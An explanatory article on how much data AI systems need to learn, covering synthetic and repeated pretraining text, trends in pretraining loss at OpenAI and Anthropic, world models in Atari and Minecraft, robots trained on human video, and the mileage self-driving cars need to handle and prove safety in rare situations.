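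Developers can also have a model write more text to train on. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which researchers at Stanford and Apple introduced in 2025, a model learns how documents in its training set relate to one another. It then writes new, related documents, and another model trains on both the originals and the new ones. In tests on models with 3 billion weights, this worked better than repeating the original documents, and it gave a substantial part of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

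In a simpler experiment, Kim and colleagues also found that a model can learn from text based on data it already has. They had a model with 300 million weights generate text, then trained an identical new model on a mixture of that and the original text. The new model did better than the old one. One theory is that this works like a small ensemble, because the new model combines what the old one learned with what it learns itself. The original text was essential, since models trained repeatedly on generated text alone can get worse.

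### Teaching mathematics to a trained model

Most of these experiments start with an untrained model, so they measure total data. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring marginal data by continuing to train Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on mathematical text.

| Training | Mathematical text | Average score on three maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Usual settings | 4 billion tokens | 30.6% |
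| Smaller batches | 4 billion tokens | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion tokens | 35.8% |
| The same, with eight models averaged | 4 billion tokens | 40.6% |
| Usual settings | 73 billion tokens | 39.2% |

The eight models did slightly better with 4 billion tokens than one model did with 73 billion, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. About half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, which take little extra compute. The 73-billion-token run used settings that another team had chosen, so some of the 17.5-fold gain may be due to poorer settings in that run.

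A multiplier of 17.5 would matter to a company with a large specialised archive, such as decades of engineering reports, but less to the bookkeeper's employer, which has ten thousand documents. Even the more efficient method used 20 times as many tokens, all of them mathematics, as Patel thinks a person takes in from all language by adulthood.

### Better data or better models?

Competitions show what is possible when data are scarce. To find what drove progress in ordinary pretraining, Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of designs and collections. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they couldn't compare losses between models trained on different text.

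Better data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so a newer design helped about as much with old data as with new. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections covered far more of the internet, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the pages that would improve a model most.

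If the two gains multiply, they reduce the computing needed by a factor of 44 over six years. The saving in data is smaller. A developer following the 20-to-1 rule would split the gain equally between a smaller model and less text, reducing each by a factor of about 6.7, roughly the square root of 44. At that rate, the text needed for a given score would halve about every 2.2 years.

Much of the improvement also comes from choosing text well, which requires a lot of text to choose from. A developer who keeps the best 5% of the web can train on fewer tokens, but someone had to collect the other 95% as well. Selection doesn't help with a procedure that three people carry out in one laboratory, because there is too little text about it to choose from.

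Results from small models may also not hold for large ones, and even Patel and Han's largest training runs were small. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think their test undervalues new designs, whose main benefit was to make much larger training runs possible without breakdowns. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient.

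### OpenAI's falling loss

Companies rarely publish comparable measurements for their largest models. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability the models assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

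Most of the improvement was recent. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is surprising, because under the Chinchilla law each improvement should be harder than the last. Halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much data with the original exponents and 7 times as much with the corrected ones. A sudden acceleration means OpenAI greatly increased its data or computing, found better methods, or did both.

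In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a lasting change in the pace of research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, when the company solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary research took effect at once, and it could also use computing power it couldn't use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that spring's model as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should be preferred only if they are better.

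The chart fits gw's account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. If the company was catching up, the improvement in 2026 is weak evidence of how fast loss will fall in 2027. A single line from GPT-4 to the latest model would give a much slower rate than METR's recent one.

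Some of the acceleration might also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and says OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. He notes that OpenAI measured loss on code, and newer models train more on code, so they could improve on this test without improving as much at everything else.

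Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's second point. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and other material, and found that the choice of material made little difference to how well loss predicted the models' abilities. But OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the makers of those models did.

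### Why lower loss may not mean less data

Even if the acceleration is real, OpenAI could have achieved it by using more text. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show whether newer models get more from each calculation. The chart would also have to include the amount of text to show whether they get more from each word.

Anthropic's reply gives a little more information. On 4 December, Kaplan, its chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) quotes the company's statement that most of its leading models used no more than 10²⁶ calculations, and adds that this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir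 Nesov replies that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

Kaplan's account makes better methods a more likely explanation for progress in general, but a developer with limited computing can still train on more data. Suppose a developer spent all 10²⁶ calculations on pretraining. At 20 tokens per weight, the model would have about 900 billion weights and train on 18 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per weight, it would have a tenth as many weights and train on 180 trillion tokens. A company could therefore both improve its algorithms and use more text every year.

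Loss is also an incomplete measure of skill. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, gives several examples using an index that combines models' results on many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of these models at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

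Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress in the best open models came from something other than lower pretraining loss, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 13.3 points a year. Among the 19 open models, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year when pretraining loss was held equal. Where this progress came from reinforcement learning, the model has become more sample-efficient only if we don't count its own practice attempts as data.

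Loss can also fall quickly while broader measures of capability improve at their usual pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long answers, so a model that predicts single tokens much better might gain less from reasoning at length.

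None of these measures shows how many examples a model needs to learn a particular skill. A developer could measure that by saving a model from each year, teaching them all the same unfamiliar task, and counting the examples each one needed. The fast learning on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to this kind of evidence than any loss curve, but it covers only one kind of task.

### How long would the gap take to close?

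If models' sample efficiency doubled every year, a thousandfold gap with humans would close in 10 years, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a millionfold gap would close in 20.

| Time to double efficiency | Thousandfold gap closes in | Millionfold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2.2 years (estimated from Patel and Han) | 22 years | 44 years |

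The time needed to close the gap depends less on its size than on how fast sample efficiency improves. At the same doubling rate, a millionfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a thousandfold gap, but halving the rate doubles the wait for either. Better use of model size could also remove part of the gap early. If the Chinchilla estimate of a factor of 204 were right, the remaining gap of 250 to 5,000 times would take 8 to 12 years to close with efficiency doubling every year.

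Progress on the Slowrun slowed after a few quick successes, so projecting from their rate can mislead. The multiplier first rose from 2.4 to 10, about two doublings. At two doublings every few weeks, a millionfold gap would close in roughly a year. q0 then raised the multiplier only from 10 to 12.9, about a third of a doubling, and its final step from 12 to 12.9 took almost four times as many passes through the text.

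The Slowrun's early gains came quickly because researchers already had methods that nobody had much reason to use while text was plentiful. Ensembles date from the 1990s, and by 2017 researchers had published ways to save several models from one training run. Once entrants have adopted the known methods, they need new discoveries to keep up the pace. AI systems that do AI research might make those discoveries faster, but the Slowrun's first few weeks aren't evidence that they will.

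It is also uncertain whether these savings would carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues found similar multipliers with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from their formulas that the benefit will last at larger scales. The open models Knoche lists were trained on about 10,000 to 25,000 times that much text. Going through such a collection 960 times would take 960 times as much computing as going through it once, and using more or larger models would add to that. For now, the methods are most practical where text is scarce, such as for a rare language or a company's specialised archive.

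## How much practice do machines need in games and robotics?

A developer who runs short of text can reuse it, but a robot arm must move for an hour to gain an hour of experience, and it may break something. Researchers have worked hardest on this problem in games. On a standard set of simple video games, programs now match an average person's score after about two hours of play. Robots are further behind. One strong system from 2026 learned tabletop tasks from 50 demonstrations each, but failed one time in eight, and one time in three when the tablecloth or lighting changed.

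### Practising in a learned simulator

Much of the reduction in the practice needed for games comes from a world model, a learned simulator in which a program can practise. The usual method repeats four steps.

1. The program plays the real game for a while, at first almost at random, and stores what it saw, did and scored.
2. It trains the world model on these records to predict what each action leads to and how many points it earns.
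3. Starting from a stored moment, the program tries out actions in the world model. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the ones that the model predicts will score well.
4. The improved program goes back to the real game, reaches situations it hasn't seen before, and stores those too.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the program has an advantage because it needs real play only to build the model, and its trial and error requires no further real play. With ten imagined moves for every real one, 100,000 real moves would give it more than a million moves to learn from, but generating the imagined ones takes computing power.

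Imagined practice is only as good as the predictions. If a world model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 15-step sequence is right throughout 86% of the time, but a 100-step sequence only 37% of the time. Programs therefore imagine short sequences and estimate how the game would go after that. For three imagined steps, the value of a situation is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³v,

where each *r* is a predicted reward, *v* is the estimated value of everything that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, suggest that even the 15 steps used by a well-known program called DreamerV3 may be too many.

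EfficientZero V2 also uses its world model to plan each move. In simulated robot-control tasks, it evaluates 32 predicted states before acting, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2, which has similar scores on some of these tasks.

Byrnes argues that comparisons between machines and people should include imagined practice. Byrnes would count all 40 million of AlphaZero's games even if it had played all but 100 of them "in its head". Mental rehearsal takes time for people too, and someone replaying a chess game in their head takes in little of what is going on around them.

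Byrnes is right to count imagined attempts if the aim is to find out whether machines learn as efficiently as brains. An employer has more reason to count only real attempts, because imagined ones don't wear out a gripper or annoy a customer.

### Two hours of Atari

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to work out how much play the best program of each period needed to reach a fixed score. On 57 Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. In simulated robot control, it doubled every 5 to 24 months for programs that could read the simulator's exact state, and every 4 to 9 months for programs that saw only images.

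Developers also trained their programs on far more play during the same period. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. Within about five years, the most ambitious project used 90 billion frames, or nearly 48 years of play. Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in scores to this extra play.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero came close to DQN's scores with 500 times less data. Sample efficiency thus doubled about nine times in less than seven years, or once every nine months. Some of this progress was easy because few researchers had tried to save data before. Dorner notes that two big gains in 2019 came mostly from adjusting the settings of a 2017 program.

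EfficientZero V2 followed in 2024. Its test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play gets 0 and an average person gets 1:

(program's score − random score) / (person's score − random score).

EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. Breakout alone contributed more than a fifth of the mean.

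| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A program that presses buttons at random rarely gets there, and a world model can't learn to predict a reward that the program has never received. Human players already know what roads are for when they start the game. The failure also shows how erratic these programs can be, since the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 in Freeway.

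Progress on this test has been slower since 2021, when EfficientZero already had a median of 1.09. *M3* (2025) was the first program with a world model but no planning to reach a human-level median. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) averaged the outputs of five copies of BBF, a program that has no world model to train in. This raised the average of the middle half of BBF's results from 0.84 to 0.96, but took eight times as much computing.

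They also tried making a single copy of BBF about five times as large. Its score fell to 0.72, probably because it fitted its few experiences too closely, and training took 14 times as much computing. This shows that a larger program can learn less from the same practice, which may also be a problem for Knoche's hypothetical driving program, a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2. However, Knoche did allow for extra measures against this kind of overfitting, and BBF is a different algorithm.

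### From diamonds to dragons in Minecraft

Minecraft is a much harder test. Players start with nothing in a randomly generated world and have to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig before they can find a diamond. People who know the game take about 20 minutes to find one, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a program called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds without letting it practise in the real game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, which included every key press and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model, which predicts the video from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognize when someone had completed a step, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings.

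The researchers then gave the program 1,000 hour-long attempts in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. An earlier program from OpenAI had trained on about 100 times as much video but rarely got beyond making sticks.

Dreamer 4 could learn mostly from video without recorded key presses. With key presses for only 100 hours of video, its predictions of what actions would do improved 85% to 100% as much as they did with all the key presses, depending on the measure. This matters because internet video almost never comes with a record of the player's actions.

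A year later, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) described a system called Mirror in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Mirror found diamonds in roughly one attempt in 20, nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. Its planner generates video of what a skilled player would see next, and a second model works out which keys would make that happen.

The second model can learn from its own failures, because even the wrong key presses give it a correct example of what those keys do. The system also varies its key presses at random. When it gets stuck, the planner keeps showing the same next step until one of these variations works, and the model learns from that success.

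Mirror found its diamonds after training on recordings with key presses, but it can also learn without them. After five hours of its own play, it outperformed every other method tested at finding a cave and at making an attractive waterfall. Those five hours are marginal data, because the planner had already trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video, and its developers had built it from a model trained on video of many other things.

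General-purpose models can finish Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents did it on the easy setting in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths, at a cost of about $520. The median person takes 45 hours to finish the main story, compared with 109 hours for the four agents combined.

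These agents wrote short programs that used existing software to walk, dig and craft, and they read the results as text instead of looking at a screen and pressing keys. They could therefore use Gemini's general knowledge and programming ability without learning to see and move, which Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours to learn. They still had a lot to learn, and took about 21 hours to discover that crystals were healing the dragon.

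### How many demonstrations does a robot need?

A robot has to see and move, but its hardware can often do more than its software can make it do. Patel argued in December 2025 that people need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. In *DUET* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2026), two people in virtual-reality headsets used two robots to sweep rubbish into a bag, move a box, tilt a whiteboard together and pass a doll. The robots' cameras and motors were good enough for these tasks, so the remaining problem was to get a program to do them.

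The hardware still slowed people down. Collecting a successful demonstration by remote control took on average 5.4 times as long as when two people did the task with their own hands. In the rubbish task, which lasted about 30 seconds, it took more than five minutes to collect each success by remote control.

Zhao and colleagues used fewer robot demonstrations by training first on recordings of people. On all four tasks, this worked better than training on 50 robot demonstrations alone. Collecting the data took about two to three and a half hours a task, 8% to 25% less time than collecting the 50 demonstrations.

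In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots on far more human video, all of it filmed from a first-person view. They tested a simulated two-armed robot on 50 tasks, with ten demonstrations of each and scenes that looked the same as in the demonstrations. The robot succeeded 34.5% of the time without human video, 44.2% after 500 hours of it and 50.1% after 5,000.

The benefit was larger when the backgrounds and table surfaces changed. A robot with 5,000 hours of video and five demonstrations of each task did better than one with no video and 50 demonstrations of each. Increasing the video from 500 to 5,000 hours roughly halved the number of demonstrations needed. The robot succeeded 42.0% of the time with 5,000 hours and 25 demonstrations, and 37.9% with 500 hours and 50 demonstrations. But when lighting, clutter and table height varied too, it succeeded only 8.3% of the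 time with ten demonstrations, even after 5,000 hours of video.

The table gives results for the final versions, which used up to 50,000 hours of human video.

| Test | Demonstrations of each task | Conditions | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, real robot | 50 | Same as in training | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 tasks, real robot | 50 | New tablecloth, lighting or both | 2.5% | 67.5% |
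| 20 tasks, real robot | 0 | Robot sees a picture of the goal | 20.0% | 30.5% |
| 50 tasks, simulated | 50 | Same as in training | – | 92.7% |
| 50 tasks, simulated | 50 | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | – | 84.6% |
| 42 harder tasks, simulated | 100 for 34 tasks, 0 for the rest | Standard and varied | – | 14.2% |

The four real tasks were stacking paper cups, folding a towel, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk. The robot tried each task ten times under each set of conditions, so one more success would raise a task's score by ten percentage points. By the formula from Tucker and colleagues, a robot that succeeds 87.5% of the time completes seven tasks on average before its first failure. At 67.5% it completes about two, so someone would have to stay close by.

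On the 50 simulated tasks, the final version did considerably better than some well-known competitors. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 70.7% in familiar conditions and 46.0% in varied ones, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 scored 43.6% and 20.7%. On the 42 harder tasks, which include tests of precision, memory and long sequences of steps, π0.5 scored only 7.1%. Some newer systems do better on these tasks than Ma and colleagues' system did.

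The version that attempted 20 real tasks without demonstrations had trained on 60,500 hours of recordings, 45,900 of human video and 14,600 of robots. By Knoche's estimate, a 12-year-old has been awake for about 55,600 hours. The robot succeeded in less than a third of its attempts, and most 12-year-olds would presumably do far better at these household tasks.

Comparing hours leaves out some of the child's advantages. Children feel what they touch and choose what to try next, while most of the robot's hours came from video of people's hands. But the researchers had removed long idle periods from the video, and a child's waking hours include many such periods.

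### Is robotics 100,000 years short of data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a 100,000-year data gap. A person would need roughly that long to read all the text that a large language model trains on. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read 12.6 trillion words in that time.

Robot data sets are tiny by comparison. The 14,600 hours of robot recordings amount to 1.7 years, and 50,000 hours of human video to 5.7 years. Ma and colleagues report that another project, Dyna-2, has used a million hours of first-person video, but even that is only 114 years. Goldberg's figure, however, compares years of reading with years of movement, and nobody knows how much movement a robot would have to see to learn as much as a language model learns from a page of text.

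One reply to Goldberg is that human video can replace much of the robot data. In simulated tests with new surroundings, pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video worked better than pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Goldberg worries that three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from flat pictures, and the experiments suggest that these movements matter a great deal. When a model learned only to predict 1,000 hours of video, the robot later succeeded 13.0% of the time with new backgrounds. When the model also learned to predict hand movements for half of the video, the robot succeeded 34.8% of the time.

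Software can evidently recover the movements from video, at least roughly. It estimated the hand positions in the internet video that made up about four-fifths of the final 50,000 hours.

Adding more video raises robots' success rate slowly. In one series of tests with everything varied, success rose from 21.5% after 100 hours of video to 42.9% after 50,000, or about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about five million years of video. But with the same 50,000 hours, adding wrist cameras and training longer on the demonstrations raised success to 68.9%. A redesigned model that also trained on robot recordings reached 84.6%. Goldberg's gap is therefore better read as an estimate for present methods than as a permanent requirement for robots.

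Simulation is another possible source of practice. Goldberg thinks it works well for walking and acrobatics but much less well for handling objects. Wang and colleagues cite a program that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects in a robot hand by sight. At ten interactions a second, that would take almost four months. They add that simulators for everyday housework could be hard to build.

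A learned world model might get around that. Hafner and colleagues trained one on robot recordings, and people could then steer a simulated robot inside it to pick things up, flip a bowl or move a towel. The predictions looked accurate, but this doesn't show that a robot could practise in the model and then do the real task. Mirror's method would be harder to transfer to robots because it depends on trying random variations until one works. A bad variation wastes a few seconds in Minecraft, but it could make a robot drop a glass or hit someone.

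Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, and letting them collect data on the job. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of experience in a decade.

But most of that experience might be repetitive. Ma and colleagues compared 100 hours of video covering 62 tasks with 100 hours covering 2,288. Their fitted trends suggest that training on the narrower set lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points when backgrounds changed. Ten thousand robots sorting parcels would quickly gather a lot of data on that task, but little that would help a robot fold towels. To collect more varied data, companies would have to find customers willing to use robots for many different jobs, including ones the robots can't yet do well.

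## How long has it taken self-driving cars to learn rare situations?

Self-driving cars have more on-the-job experience than any other robots. Google began its project, now a separate company called Waymo, in 2009. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional help from the person at the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and by October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities. Engineers spent much of the decade between the 2010 announcement and the taxi service on situations that a driver might meet once a year or once in a lifetime.

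### What a new driver can do

People get a driving licence after very little practice. California requires learners under 18 to practise for 50 hours with an adult, including 10 at night. People who pass the British test have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. At 25 miles an hour, 60 hours of practice covers 1,500 miles.

A new driver is still much more dangerous than an experienced one. *Driving experience, crashes and traffic citations of teenage beginning drivers* (McCartt, Shabanova and Leaf, 2003) found that teenagers' risk of a first crash was 5.3% in the first month after getting a licence, compared with an average of 2.5% a month over the next 11. The risk was highest in the first 500 miles. Among new drivers in Nova Scotia, the crash rate fell by about 41% within seven months and about 60% within two years (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003).

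Both Nova Scotia figures fit a power law of practice with an exponent of about 0.28, which means the crash rate halves each time a driver's experience grows 12-fold. A driver whose rate halves in the first year would need another 11 years to halve it again. Some of the fall must come from drivers growing older and calmer, and the crash records can't separate this from the effect of practice.

Waymo's cars needed far more practice than a learner before anyone would let them drive alone. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, recalls that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next 10 million. It reached the 20 million total in early 2020, before the public service in Phoenix went driverless, and a person sat ready to take over for nearly all of those miles. The total is about 13,000 times a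 learner's 1,500 miles. This ratio is a fair measure of how much driving Waymo had to pay for, but it overstates the difference in learning ability because it compares the data a teenager adds to what they already know with nearly everything the machine ever learned about roads.

### Why rare situations take so many miles

The table compares how often rare events would happen to an American who drives 13,000 miles a year and to a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week, which is about Waymo's pace in late 2026.

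| The event happens once in | One driver meets it every | The fleet meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 9 months | 600 times a week |
| 1 million miles | 77 years | 6 times a week |
| 100 million miles | 7,700 years | Every 17 weeks |

A small test fleet is in nearly the same position as the single driver. With ten cars each covering 1,000 miles a week, it would meet the once-in-a-million-miles event about once every two years, and its engineers would have one recording to learn from.

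Each further cut in failures also takes more driving than the last. As an invented example, suppose a car fails whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation, and there are four groups of such situations. Ten situations each occur once every 100,000 miles, 100 each occur once every million, 1,000 each occur once every 10 million, and 10,000 each occur once every 100 million. Each group therefore causes one failure per 10,000 miles at first. Suppose also that once the fleet has met a situation, engineers permanently fix how the cars handle it.

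| Miles driven so far | Average distance between failures | Failures removed per 10,000 miles since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 miles | – |
| 300,000 | 3,600 miles | 1.2 |
| 3 million | 5,700 miles | 1.0 |
| 30 million | 12,600 miles | 1.0 |
| 300 million | 201,000 miles | 0.7 |

Each tenfold increase in driving removes about as many failures as the one before, or fewer. The last row shows a big jump because the invented list of situations ends there. Real roads have even rarer situations, and a developer can't know how many.

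Like Novikov's model, the example leaves out generalisation, which is how people handle rare situations. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles each, so most people never meet a particular one-in-10-million situation. Yet at the American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, a lifetime of driving carries only about a 1% chance of a death. People can handle a mattress on the motorway the first time they see one there because they already know what mattresses are like. A machine that has to encounter each rare situation to learn it needs a fleet to gather the experience. Even if a machine generalises well, its developers need a fleet to find where its generalisations fail.

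### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Learning to drive safely and proving it are different problems, and the proof can take longer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the numbers in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the American statistics they used, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

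e^(−rn).

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, *n* has to be large enough that a fleet exactly as deadly as people would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. A fleet covering 6 million miles a week would take 46 weeks.

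Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of passing would be only 22%. To support the same claim, it would need 435 million miles in total if it had one death, and 578 million if it had two. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The current fleet would need 28 years to drive that far, and a safer fleet would need longer because deaths would be rarer.

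Counting less serious crashes tests a car's safety sooner. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. But a car could be good at avoiding minor crashes and bad at avoiding rare fatal ones.

These calculations all assume that the driver stays the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks is, strictly speaking, testing a new driver each time, and it has to argue that miles driven with earlier versions still count. Continual changes are the quickest way to improve the software, but they make it harder to prove how well it drives.

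Teenagers don't have to provide this kind of proof. A driving test lasts well under an hour, and the authorities accept it because millions of people with similar brains have passed before and gone on to drive tolerably well. The first driverless cars had no such record. Part of the lag in driving therefore came from the cars being an unfamiliar kind of learner, and later machines may avoid some of that delay.

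### How safe are Waymo's cars now?

Waymo publishes its driverless miles by area, and they total 271 million through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo says the human benchmark is for surface streets.

| Driverless miles | Period | Fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths | Fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed |
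|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | Through December 2025 | 92% | 83% |
| 221 million | Through March 2026 | 94% | 82% |
| 271 million | Through June 2026 | 95% | 82% |

The 95% reduction means that Waymo had about three serious crashes, 55 fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Because three is so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, assuming the human benchmark is right, so the rise from 92% to 95% may be luck. The airbag figure is based on far more crashes, and it hardly changed while the total distance grew by 60%.

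The figure could be flat because the cars have stopped improving, but also because Waymo counts crashes its cars can't learn to prevent, such as when another driver hits a stationary taxi from behind. The company was also adding less familiar streets, which could have held back the average. Its earlier research, covering 56.7 million miles, reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, but 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

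Waymo made these comparisons itself, and the human average includes drunk, exhausted and newly licensed drivers. An alert, sober 45-year-old would be a harder standard. Still, the difference is too large for the mix of drivers to explain easily, and the method counts Waymo's crashes even when someone else was at fault.

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars prevent injuries but, so far, much weaker evidence about deaths. Its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck the rider. A strict reading of Kalra and Paddock would count both crashes, so Waymo would need at least 578 million miles to show that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate. That is harsher than the standard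 for human drivers, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

### From the first forecasts to the present fleet

People who knew the technology well expected all this much sooner. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his eldest son could get a licence in four and a half years and the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. When that time was up, the first public driverless service was still months away and would cover only some suburbs of Phoenix. In 2018, Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced plans for up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

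Waymo had at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Waymo was giving "over half a million" rides a week in November, about a fourteenth of the 2018 target. Tesla has about 1,300 robotaxis, according to Kothari.

The invented example suggests one reason for such errors. Someone who watches a car improve from one failure in 2,500 miles to one in 5,700 after 3 million miles of driving might expect another 3 million to help as much. In the example, that would take ten times as many miles. But some of the delay was commercial. Waymo didn't need to solve any new driving problem to buy 20,000 cars, and it evidently decided not to.

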